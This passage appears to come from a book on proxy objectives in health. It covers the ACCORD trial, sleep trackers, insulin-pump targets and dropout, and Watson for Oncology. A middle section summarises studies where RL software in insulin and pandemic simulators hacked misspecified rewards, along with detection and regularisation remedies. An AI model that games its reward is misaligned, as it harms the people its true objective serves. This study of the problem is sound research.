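Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that two changes can lead to better outcomes. One is to let the reward refer to the full state of the world, including the attributes the designer cannot score, so that the system could have a rule against reducing them. For Ana, this rule would keep her at one hour of exercise, where she is safe but misses the improvement available at two. The other change is to let the person revise the reward over time. Ana would accept the first extra hour, notice that the next one did her no good, and change the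 objective. That gets her to 2.83, provided the system moves slowly enough for her to notice and lets her change the objective.

### A glucose target and a sleep score

In the ACCORD trial, doctors pushed a health metric hard without any learning software. The trial enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. The metric was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. People with lower HbA1c tend to have fewer heart attacks and live longer, so the researchers tested whether lowering it to normal levels would save lives. They randomly assigned patients to an intensive group, with a target below 6.0%, or a standard group, with a target of 7.0% to 7.9%. In the intensive group, doctors added drugs and raised doses until patients reached the target or could tolerate no more.

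Within a year, the median HbA1c had fallen to 6.4% in the intensive group, compared with 7.5% in the standard group. But *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (ACCORD Study Group, 2008) reported 257 deaths in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, or roughly one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. The trial's leaders ended the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years, 17 months early. Patients in the intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, but about three times as many episodes of low glucose that needed medical help. In addition, 28% of them gained more than ten kilograms, compared with 14% in the standard group.

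Because ACCORD assigned patients at random, it is strong evidence that this strategy, with these drugs and this target, increased deaths in these patients. It does not show that low glucose killed them. Within the trial, Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010) found the excess deaths among intensively treated patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%, not among those who reached lower levels. The harm may therefore have come from what doctors did to patients whose HbA1c did not fall enough, although this comparison was not randomised and those patients may have been sicker to begin with. ADVANCE, a similar trial with a target of 6.5% or less and a slower approach, found no increase in deaths among 11,140 patients. Doctors can evidently improve a glucose metric without increasing deaths, depending on how and how far they lower it.

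Neither trial was about patients' wishes. The doctors in ACCORD wanted their patients to live longer, and the patients presumably wanted that too. ACCORD shows how a metric can diverge from health, and a system that fully respected its users' desire for a long life could have made the same mistake.

Sleep trackers raise a different problem because the user does the optimising. *Orthosomnia* (Baron, Abbott and colleagues, 2017) describes three patients who came to a sleep clinic preoccupied with their trackers' figures. They spent extra time in bed to raise their recorded hours, which can make insomnia worse. After a night of laboratory monitoring showed that one patient had normal deep sleep, she still wanted to know why her tracker reported poor sleep. Three cases show that this can happen, but not how often, or whether the trackers caused the worry or attracted people who already worried.

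An experiment by Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of the score itself. The researchers gave wrist monitors to 63 people with insomnia, then used invented scores to tell some that they had slept well and others that they had slept badly. Those given bad scores reported worse mood and felt less alert during the day. Actual sleep cannot explain the difference, because the scores did not depend on it. The study measured how people felt over a single day, so it does not show that months of tracking make people anxious about sleep.

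There is also evidence of benefit. Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023) gave people with insomnia symptoms data from sleep wearables and help interpreting it, and their insomnia improved more than that of a comparison group who received general sleep education. The harm seems to depend partly on what people do with the score. A product that grades their sleep out of a hundred each morning encourages them to try to raise the grade, and trying hard to sleep tends to keep people awake.

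### The insulin simulator and its two objectives

It is unethical to deliberately over-optimise a treatment in patients, so researchers use simulators. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained software to give insulin to a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the software received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose the next dose. Its reward was based on glycaemic risk, a medical score of how dangerous a glucose level is.

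Pan and colleagues then judged the software by the expected cost of treatment, which they took to be the true objective for a hypothetical patient with little money. This cost combined emergency visits for low glucose, at $1,350 each, and insulin, at $0.32 a unit. The researchers trained models of increasing size to see what more capable software would do. The larger models lowered the risk further, but they used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall.

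The prices give a break-even point:

$1,350 ÷ $0.32 per unit ≈ 4,200 units

A treatment that prevents one emergency visit saves the patient money only if it uses fewer than about 4,200 extra units of insulin. A larger model that gave five more units a day than a smaller one would use that much in about 2.3 years, so it would have to prevent at least one more visit in that time to pay for itself. The larger models did not prevent enough visits to offset the cost of the insulin they used. Judged by cost, they had over-optimised the wrong thing, although a doctor looking at the same results would see a safer patient.

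In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same simulator with the roles reversed. They rewarded the software for reducing the cost of treatment and took health risk as the true objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps this arrangement. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) treat each objective in turn as the one a person might want, and give both formulas.

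The cost formula charges $0.32 for each unit of insulin. It adds a charge for every five-minute step in which glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the usual threshold for low glucose:

(10 × $1,350) ÷ (12 × 24 × 365) ≈ $0.13

The denominator is the number of five-minute steps in a year, so the formula implies that someone whose glucose was low all year would need ten emergency visits. Five minutes of low glucose costs the same as 0.4 units of insulin, and an hour costs about $1.54. High glucose costs nothing, however high it goes, unless the patient dies, which carries an enormous penalty. The cheapest policy is therefore to give only enough insulin to keep the patient alive.

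Laidlaw and colleagues found that software trained on cost alone scored about eight times worse for health risk than the ordinary controller they compared it with.

The health formula has its own peculiarities. For a glucose level b, it computes

risk = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

This measure is zero at a blood glucose level of about 139 milligrams per decilitre and rises in both directions. It is 25 at a level of 70, and about 56 at both 50 and 400. Some patients would dispute that 50 and 400 are equally bad, because a level of 50 can make a person confused or unconscious within the hour, while 400 usually does its damage more slowly. The version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print also deducts 10 for each unit of insulin, so even the objective that stands for health penalises use of the drug.

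### What "true" means in these experiments

In the simulator studies, the researchers chose the true objective, and the simulator contains no information about what the patient wants. If a controller gives more insulin and reduces risk at greater expense, this is a failure caused by a bad proxy under Pan and colleagues' standard, but it may be an improvement under Laidlaw and colleagues' standard. When researchers say that software exploited its reward, they mean that it did badly by a particular standard, so readers need to know which standard was used.

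Neither standard is the same as the patient's welfare, so both would be proxies if the aim were to make the patient's life go well. The cost formula includes the cost of an emergency visit but not the fear and injury that go with it. The health formula leaves out meals, sleep and attention, and it counts money only through the deduction for insulin.

There is a case for minimising health risk rather than cost. Almost nobody would want a controller that keeps them barely alive to save on insulin. Pan and colleagues' larger models made their patient safer, while Laidlaw and colleagues' cost-minimising controller put its patient in danger. But concern about cost is realistic. As Pan and colleagues point out, people do ration insulin because they cannot afford it, and a safer treatment will not protect patients who have to abandon it. A poorer patient probably has a limited budget and wants the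 best health it will buy. Neither formula expresses this goal, which is to minimise health risk within a spending limit.

In both experiments, the software sacrificed whichever objective the researchers left out of the reward, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts. However, the true objective fell for only five of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested across four simulators. The proxy and the true objective were positively correlated in most cases, including some of those that failed. A good correlation in ordinary conditions is therefore weak protection against a system that can change those conditions.

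### A pandemic policy that ignored politics

Another of the simulators applies the same test to public health by modelling the spread of COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the software receives test results and tightens, relaxes or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. Pan and colleagues rewarded the software for limiting both illness and restrictions. The true objective also took into account how unpopular it is to tighten restrictions when people can see little sign of infection.

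Small models imposed restrictions only after cases rose. Larger ones imposed them early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. The larger models therefore did better on the two measures in the reward, but they did worse on the true objective. This decline appeared abruptly once the models passed a certain size, a change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Monitoring that looks for a gradual decline could miss it.

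Many epidemiologists would have praised the larger models for acting early, which is standard advice for a fast-spreading disease. Only the political term in the objective reflects what the public will tolerate, so omitting it resembles ignoring a user's objections in a health system. But a government can have good reasons to accept a few weeks of unpopularity, and whether the larger models went wrong depends on how much weight public resistance should get.

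Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' formula includes a large political penalty for tightening restrictions by one level when less than 0.5% of the population is infected, critically ill or dead. The penalty grows as that share shrinks and reaches 10 when it is zero, the same as for a day with the entire population in critical condition. A day at the strictest level of restrictions has a penalty of only 0.1, so one tightening before the first infection counts as much as a hundred days of the strictest lockdown. No government or voter weighs these outcomes this way. The formula works well as a test of whether software will score badly on a term left out of its objective, but the size of the resulting loss is a poor guide to how bad the early restrictions would have been.

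### Spotting a bad policy by comparison

Designers often cannot measure the true objective while a system is running, so Pan and colleagues asked whether designers could detect problems without measuring it. They started with a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable, though not optimal. They then measured how differently a new policy behaved in the same situations, treating a large difference as a warning.

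The researchers tested detectors for problematic policies on the traffic and pandemic simulators. For the pandemic, they had 13 policies, six of which they had labelled problematic. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gets 50%. A detector based on the average difference in behaviour scored 45% or 60%, depending on the formula. One based on the spread between the largest and smallest differences scored 88%, but only 57% on one of the traffic problems. No detector worked well everywhere, and a designer facing a new problem would not know which to trust. A detector that flags every departure from current practice also cannot distinguish a problematic policy from an unusually good one.

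### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use the trusted policy during training instead of afterwards. Their trusted insulin controller imitates a conventional feedback rule used in some real pumps, and their trusted pandemic policy imitates a mix of simple rules and strategies that governments have used. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true objective in the situations that arise under the trusted policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the trusted policy.

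This suggests a remedy. The correlation holds in familiar situations, so the system should improve the proxy without straying far from them. The software maximises

proxy reward − λ × distance from the trusted policy

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their theory, λ should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true objective. For a correlation of 0.9 this factor is 0.44, and for a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.87, so a weaker proxy calls for a tighter leash.

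The choice of distance measure mattered a great deal. Developers of language models commonly compare actions, which here would mean penalising the software for choosing doses that the trusted controller would be unlikely to choose at the same moment. But the insulin software makes 288 decisions a day. If each dose is only slightly smaller than usual, no single action looks strange, yet over hours and days the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy leads to each situation, such as a given glucose level. By this measure, a policy that keeps a patient at 300 for a week differs greatly from the trusted controller, even if each dose was close to normal.

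The table gives scores on the true objective, where numbers closer to zero are better. For each kind of penalty, it shows the best variant.

| How the researchers trained the software | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, staying close in actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, staying close in situations | −47.6 | −10.24 |
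| True objective itself | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Keeping actions similar to the trusted policy's prevented disaster in both simulators but barely improved on that policy. Keeping situations similar achieved about 86% of the possible improvement for insulin and 21% for the pandemic. Staying close to what governments did probably explains the smaller pandemic gain, if the best policy was very different.

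These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that scored best on the true objective, which a real designer could not see. They found, however, that penalties on situations worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions. Their mathematical guarantee is also limited. It gives a lower bound on the change in the true objective. If training raises that bound above zero, the system has certainly improved on the trusted policy, but there is no guarantee that training can raise it that far.

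The effect on a user depends heavily on who chose the trusted policy. A controller that stays close to standard care will repeat whatever standard care gets wrong for that person. The guarantee also requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true objective. If Ana is already exercising more than she would like, her welfare falls as her steps increase, and staying close to her present routine only limits the harm.

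*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* takes a more pessimistic approach, training the software to do as well as possible under the worst of the true objectives that fit the assumed correlation. This suits a designer who knows that something is missing from the reward but not what. In the pandemic simulator, though, both this method and a variant of Laidlaw and colleagues' method failed to identify the political term as the missing one and gave it a weight of zero.

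### Repairing the reward from feedback

The other approach is to keep the flawed reward and correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, proposed a method that works in rounds. The software first trains on the proxy. Someone then compares records of what it did with records of what a reference policy did, and says which they prefer. From these answers, the method learns a correction and adds it to the proxy:

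repaired reward = original proxy + correction

The software trains on the repaired reward, and the next round begins.

The method assumes the original reward was mostly sensible. It is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it already ranks two records as the person does. Where the rankings differ, the method is weighted towards lowering the reward for the bad behaviour rather than raising it for the good. In the insulin simulator, with cost as the proxy, this would mean lowering the reward for withholding insulin. The constraint that keeps corrections small weakens over the rounds, so a badly wrong proxy can still change completely.

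The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four simulators the team tried, including those for insulin and the pandemic. The method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and staying close to the reference policy, and usually needed fewer comparisons. It also worked when the reference policy was random, which is useful when no trusted policy exists.

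When the researchers trained new software on the repaired insulin reward for longer than they had during the repair, performance eventually got worse. Longer training on the repaired pandemic and traffic rewards did no harm. The insulin repair had removed the flaws exposed by that point, but longer training apparently exposed others. A team that repaired a reward before release and then let the system keep learning would need to keep collecting feedback.

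In these tests, a program generated the preferences from the true objective, with some random noise, because the team judged that hiring experts would cost too much. No patients or doctors took part. Each record in the insulin simulator covers 5,760 steps, or 20 days of readings every five minutes. A program can add up the risk over all 20 days, but a person comparing two records might notice one frightening night and miss a slow upward drift. It is therefore unclear how well the repair would work with human preferences.

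Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written description could replace so many comparisons. Language models turned the description into a reward, either by writing the reward directly or by using the description to judge pairs of imagined outcomes. The researchers scored each reward by how closely its ranking of simulated outcomes matched the true objective's ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

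With a realistic description of the health objective for insulin, the reward scored 0.27 when a model wrote it directly and 0.85 when a model judged imagined outcomes. For the pandemic objective with political cost, the same two methods scored −0.37 and −0.43, so both rewards ranked outcomes the wrong way round more often than not. The description made clear that the software should resist tightening restrictions when infections were low, but omitted that tightening them once at such a time could be as bad as the whole population falling critically ill. No reader would have guessed this. Even a description that spelled out the trade-offs raised the scores only to −0.14 and 0.32.

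The method did much better with comparisons generated from the objective itself, scoring 0.73 for the same pandemic objective after 2,000 of them. For insulin, it scored 0.74 when the comparisons favoured low health risk and 0.71 when they favoured low cost, so it learned both preferences about equally well.

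## Insulin pumps and the glucose target

The insulin controllers in those simulators were trained to raise a reward. Most automated pumps on sale instead follow a fixed control rule and have no reward to exploit, but their wearers can still object to the target, the limits around it and the work of keeping the automation running. At two American clinics, roughly a third of the people who tried the first commercial model stopped using its automatic mode within six months.

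People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin lets glucose climb, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years and can lead within hours or days to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. If they take too much, glucose falls, and a severe low can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or, rarely, death. A pump delivers a slow background flow of insulin, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, mostly for meals. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that engineers call the current systems "hybrid" because the wearer still has to programme the insulin for meals.

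The usual health metric is time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

### From a sensor reading to a dose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of these systems, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System* reproduces the agency's review, which describes the control loop in detail. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, and a transmitter sends the pump a new value every five minutes. In automatic mode, the pump uses these values to raise, lower or stop the basal insulin.

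The 670G steers glucose toward its target using proportional-integral-derivative control, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. This standard engineering method adds three terms based on how far glucose is from the target now, how far it has been from the target over time, and how fast it is rising or falling. The last term serves as a rough forecast. Some other pumps forecast explicitly, using a model to predict the wearer's glucose.

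Medtronic's formula is proprietary, but a toy version with invented weights shows the principle. It leaves out the accumulated term:

basal rate = 1.0 + 0.01 × (G − 120) + 0.3 × (change in G per minute)

Here G is glucose in mg/dL and the rate is in units of insulin per hour. If glucose is steady at 160, the pump gives 1.4 units an hour. If it is at 160 but falling by 2 a minute, the pump gives 0.8, less than the normal rate, even though glucose is still above the target. Lowering the target from 120 to 100 would raise both rates by 0.2 units an hour. An engineer could make that change in seconds, so disputes about the target are mostly about who may set it and what happens when the sensor is wrong.

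The forecast is easier to see in manual mode, where the wearer sets the basal rate but can switch on a feature that stops insulin before a low. The wearer picks a low limit between 50 and 90, and the pump stops the insulin if it predicts that glucose will be no more than 20 above that limit within about 30 minutes. With a limit of 70, someone at 150 and falling by 2 a minute will reach 90 in 30 minutes at that rate, so the pump stops their insulin while their glucose is still well above the target. It also sounds an alarm, and the wearer can restart the insulin at any time. If they don't respond, the insulin stays off for up to two hours.

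Automatic mode has a different safeguard. The pump switches to a steady, precautionary rate if it has been giving unusually large or small amounts of insulin, if the sensor disagrees with a blood test, or if no reading has arrived for more than five minutes. The wearer cannot choose or refuse this state. If they don't fix the problem within 90 minutes, the pump returns to manual mode. In every mode, an alarm sounds when glucose falls to 50, and the wearer cannot turn it off.

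*Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* explains that the 670G's successor, the MiniMed 780G, sets its basal rates largely according to how much insulin the person needed over the previous five to seven days. This changes how the pump reaches the glucose target but does not change the target itself.

### One target and many blood tests

The 670G insulin pump aimed for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL. Medtronic's *About Auto Mode* states that the wearer could raise the target temporarily to 150 for exercise and other events. The wearer could not set a lower target or make 150 the everyday one.

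In the trial that supported its approval, 123 people aged 14 to 75 used the system for about three months. Their average time in range rose from 66.7% to 72.2%, a gain of about 80 minutes a day, and nobody had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the training and attention participants received.

To keep the automation running, wearers had to calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick blood test at least every 12 hours, and Medtronic recommended three or four calibrations a day. The pump could also require a blood test before it would enter or stay in automatic mode. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) instructs wearers not to calculate their own doses from the sensor, because its readings can differ from a blood test. Yet the pump used the same sensor to adjust basal insulin day and night.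 The distinction can be defended, because a pump can correct a small basal change five minutes later, while nobody can take back a large bolus. But it meant that wearers still had to prick their fingers several times a day.

The pump also left automatic mode fairly often, an average of 5.8 times a week in a study of children aged 7 to 13, *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*. One cause was glucose that stayed high for too long. This exit is a safety measure, because persistently high glucose may mean that the tube is blocked or the sensor is faulty, and a pump that kept adding insulin could cause a severe low later. But it also meant that wearers had to take over when their glucose was already out of control.

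### Who stopped, and why

*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. At least 28% were no longer using automatic mode at three months, 34% at six and 33% at twelve. Of the 26 who had stopped by the end of the year, 16 cited sensor problems, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. Those who continued mostly did so because they wanted more time in range, so both groups may have cared about their glucose but differed in how much trouble the pump gave them.

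Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020), in *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*, tracked 92 children and young adults, of whom 28 (30%) stopped using the system within six months. Those who stopped rated difficulty with calibrations, the number of alarms and the time needed to make the system work as its worst features. Some were also disappointed with their glucose control, and parents mentioned the expense. People who started with poorer control were more likely to stop. Each extra percentage point of HbA1c, the blood test of average glucose, multiplied the odds of stopping by 2.7, although the plausible range was 1.1 to 6.3.

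Counting only the people who stopped using automatic mode understates how much its use fell. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports that the same 92 people used automatic mode 65.5% of the time in the first month and 51.2% by the sixth. Their time in range still rose, from 50.7% to 56.9%. But 21 of the 28 who gave up automatic mode also stopped wearing the glucose sensor, and so lost its alarms.

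Other clinics had lower rates of stopping. The Endocrine Society (2019) reported that 16 of 83 patients (19%) at Boston Children's Hospital stopped within months, mainly because they objected to the number of calibrations and to being forced out of automatic mode. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, 10 of 71 children stopped, and their starting HbA1c did not differ from that of the children who continued. All these studies observed patients who had chosen the pump, so the clinics' rates may differ because of the training, the patients or the length of follow-up.

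Formal trials were a poor guide to dropout in ordinary use. Medicine Matters reported a rate of 38%, compared with 5% in the trial that led to the pump's approval for the same age group. Trial participants are usually more motivated and get more help from staff.

Few of these people said they left because of the target. Most left because of the burden of using the system, and many would probably still have left if the 670G had an adjustable target but the same sensor and alarms.

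### What wearers wanted and what makers feared

Wearers wanted different glucose targets. Some people with good control wanted a target below 120, because they already did better than that by hand. Others feared lows and would have felt safer with a higher target. Fallabel (2025) reports in *Insulet's Updated Omnipod 5 Algorithm Approved by FDA* that a lower target and smoother automation were the two improvements that users of a rival pump had requested most over three years. Users also complained that alarms disturbed their sleep and social life. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, notes that inaccurate sensors set off some of these alarms.

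The main argument for refusing a lower target was the danger of low glucose. The sensor in the 670G differed from a laboratory measurement by 9.64% on average when the wearer calibrated it three or four times a day, and that average includes some much larger errors. If the sensor reads 30% too high for a few hours, a pump that holds the reading at 120 is holding true glucose at about 92. With a target of 100, true glucose would be about 77, and a little exercise could take it below 70. A falsely high reading can lead the pump to give too much insulin and can also prevent the alarm from sounding, according to the FDA's documents, and the wearer may be asleep at the time.

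The same argument explains the calibrations and some of the alarms. They burdened people because the sensor wasn't reliable enough to leave alone.

These reasons do not all involve paternalism. A maker who refuses a target of 100 because the sensor cannot support it safely is dealing with a measurement problem, since the person asking for that target does not want a seizure. Waking someone whose glucose has fallen to 50 is at most soft paternalism, since low glucose impairs judgement and a sleeping person cannot make decisions. If better sensors made 100 reasonably safe, refusing it to an informed adult who accepted the remaining risk would be harder to defend. A maker could still reply that it sells one device to thousands of people and cannot check who has understood the risk.

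A higher glucose target makes lows less likely, so the danger of lows cannot justify refusing one. The argument against a higher target is that years of higher glucose damage the body. Someone who has had a frightening low at night may know this and still prefer a target of 150. Overriding that preference for her own good would be hard paternalism. In discussing the risks of pumps in general, the FDA noted in its review that some patients were willing to accept a greater risk of ketoacidosis and high glucose in return for the benefits of a pump. The 670G gave an individual wearer little room to act on such a preference.

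### Pumps that users programmed themselves

From about 2013, some people with diabetes, unwilling to wait for the manufacturers, wrote and shared software that read a commercial glucose sensor and sent commands to a commercial pump. Dana Lewis, a founder of OpenAPS, began because she slept through her sensor's alarm and wanted a louder one, whereas many 670G wearers wanted fewer alarms. OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop let users choose their own targets and inspect or change the code. Users assembled the systems themselves, originally without a regulator's approval, and took responsibility for the result.

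The strongest evidence on these systems comes from the CREATE trial in New Zealand, which Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 44 people to a version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation. About half the participants were children. After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or nearly three and a half hours a day. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Two people in the open-source group withdrew because of connection problems.

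Random assignment makes this good evidence that the software worked. About a quarter of the gap came from the decline in the comparison group, so the 10-point rise is a more cautious estimate of what a new user might gain. The trial followed 97 people for 24 weeks, which was too small to rule out rare accidents. It compared automation with no automation, so it cannot show whether people do better when they control the settings.

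Comparisons with the 670G address that question more directly, but the evidence is weaker. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* summarises a British study of 68 people, in which 30 users of open-source systems spent 78.5% of their time in range and 38 users of the 670G spent 68.2%. Time below range was similar, at 3.2% and 2.6%. The study did not randomly assign participants, and people willing to build their own system are likely to be unusually skilled and committed.

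Open-source users also seem to have stayed longer. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed 558 people, whose average time in range rose from 67% to 73%. Over six months, 15 reported that they had stopped using Loop and another 62 stopped sending data without explanation, so the true dropout rate was between 3% and 14%. Even the upper figure is about half the rate that Messer and colleagues found, although people who have put effort into building a system have more reason to keep using it.

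### What commercial pumps allow now

Manufacturers have since adopted much of what those users wanted. The MiniMed 780G offers targets of 100, 110 and 120, and a temporary target of 150 for up to 24 hours, according to Innolitics. The wearer and a health professional agree the settings before the automation starts. The wearer can also change the active insulin time, which is how long the pump counts a dose as active, from two to eight hours. A shorter time makes the pump correct high glucose more aggressively. The 670G did not offer a target of 100, but that target is recommended for the 780G, together with an active insulin time of two hours.

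Insulet's Omnipod 5 used to allow targets from 110 to 150. In June 2026 the company began distributing an update with six targets from 100 to 150 (Debbarma, 2026). A wearer who fears lows can keep the target at 150 permanently, which the 780G does not allow. According to Fierce Biotech, the update also keeps the pump in automatic mode with fewer interruptions, even during prolonged high glucose, which was one of the things that forced 670G users back to manual control.

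Results with these newer pumps are encouraging. In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, 4,120 users spent 76.2% of their time in range and 2.5% below 70, within the recommended maximum of 4%. These averages combine people using different targets, and the analysis did not record severe lows. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that users of several newer systems, including the 780G and Loop, typically kept the automation on more than 80% of the time. Insulet claims that the target of 100 on the Omnipod 5 increases time in range without meaningfully affecting time below range, but the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

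The FLAIR trial compared the 670G with Medtronic's newer system in adolescents and young adults. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the newer system gave more time in range, a similar amount of low glucose and fewer alerts. It also gave correction boluses automatically, which the 670G did not, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the adjustable target. A cleaner test would give everyone the same pump and let only half choose the target.

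### Counting the people who quit

Abandonment gives a designer who cares only about glucose a reason to listen to users. Imagine that 100 people receive a strict pump, with a tight target and many alarms, and another 100 receive a looser one. The strict pump adds 10 percentage points of time in range for those who keep using it, but 30 people quit. The looser pump adds 8 points, and 5 people quit. If people who quit gain nothing, the average gains are:

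strict: (70 × 10 + 30 × 0) ÷ 100 = 7.0 points

looser: (95 × 8 + 5 × 0) ÷ 100 = 7.6 points

The looser pump does more for the group, although the strict one does more for each person who stays. A short trial could easily make the strict pump look better for the group. If staff kept dropout down to 5% for both pumps, the strict one would average 9.5 points and the looser one would still average 7.6.

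This comparison depends on the assumption that quitters gain nothing. If they learned something that left them 3 points better off than before, the strict pump would average 7.9, slightly more than the looser one's 7.75. If they ended up 2 points worse off, the strict pump would average 6.4 and the looser one 7.5. The second case is plausible for people like the 21 young patients who also stopped wearing their sensors.

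Patients also differ in how much they benefit, which the average doesn't show. Messer and colleagues found that people with poorer glucose control were more likely to quit, and that in the same group of patients, those with high starting HbA1c improved most. A strict pump could therefore drive away the people with the most to gain.

This calculation protects users only to the extent that they are willing to stop using the automation. Like Carla with her toothbrush prompts, someone who hates the alarms but keeps the automation on for fear of low glucose counts as a full 10-point success, however badly she sleeps.

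## Treatment recommendations ranked by survival

Someone wearing an insulin pump can switch off the automation, but a cancer patient whose doctor consults a treatment recommender may not know the software exists. The recommender only gives the doctor a list of treatments, and their order depends on a view of what treatment is for.

### From predicted outcomes to a ranked list

In the simplest design, the software uses a patient's details, such as age and the type and stage of the tumour, to predict the outcome of each treatment. It then reduces each prediction to a score and ranks the treatments by score. More data can improve the predictions, but it does not determine how they should be scored.

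Suppose treatment A gives a patient 24 months of life and treatment B gives her 20, but A has harsher side effects. Health economists handle this with a quality weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. If life on A has a weight of 0.6 and life on B has a weight of 0.8, the quality-adjusted totals are:

A: 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 months

B: 20 × 0.8 = 16.0 months

Ranking by survival puts A first, at 24 months to B's 20. Ranking by quality-adjusted survival puts B first if the patient gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.8. The order flips if A's weight rises above about 0.67 or B's falls below 0.72, with the other unchanged. A patient who minded the side effects slightly less, and gave A a weight of 0.7, would get 16.8 quality-adjusted months from A and should choose it. The software can't determine from a scan or blood test whether she would give A a weight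 of 0.6 or 0.7.

Adjusting for quality does not make the ranking neutral either. The patient might accept the weights of 0.6 and 0.8 but want above all to attend her son's wedding in 22 months. If the survival figures are averages and the risk of dying is the same every month, her chance of living that long is 40% with A (e^(−22/24)) and 33% with B (e^(−22/20)). She may reasonably choose A, although the quality-adjusted list puts it second.

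### What Watson for Oncology ranked

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. The software labelled treatments green (recommended), yellow (for consideration) or red (not recommended). In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) objected that it ranked treatments by length of life. She based this on the outcome statistics behind the ranking, but these measured disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. This is a different objective from length of life, since a treatment can delay a relapse without delaying death.

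Accounts of how IBM trained the system suggest that neither measure fully explains the order of the list. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of training cases that served as the system's "ground truth". According to a 2018 report by the news site STAT, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patients. The report concluded that the doctors' own treatment preferences drove the recommendations. STAT's earlier investigation, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, counted a couple of dozen doctors who trained the system, all at the New York hospital.

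Watson therefore seems largely to have reproduced what specialists at one hospital would choose. They presumably weighed side effects as well as survival, so "length of life" is too simple a description of the objective. But this makes the value judgement harder for a patient to challenge. If she knew that a list was ranked by survival, she would know what it left out, but the specialists didn't state how they weighed survival against side effects, so she has no stated weighting to dispute.

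Choosing the evidence also involved judgement. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) point out in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* that the software linked to the studies behind its advice but did not show how it scored them against each other. When a Copenhagen hospital tried it on 31 virtual patients, about a third of the recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third were completely different. The Danish doctors complained that Watson gave weight to American studies they would have disregarded.

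The results were more favourable to Watson in the Thai hospital study by Suwanvecho and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM. A panel of cancer doctors compared Watson's recommendation with the treatment the hospital had actually given, without knowing which was which. In 219 of 313 pairs, the two treatments were identical or both acceptable. The panel rejected Watson's option in 75 pairs and the hospital's in 47, including 28 pairs in which it rejected both. "Acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practice, which favoured the hospital. However, the researchers included only cases where Watson's options were available in Thailand, which favoured Watson.

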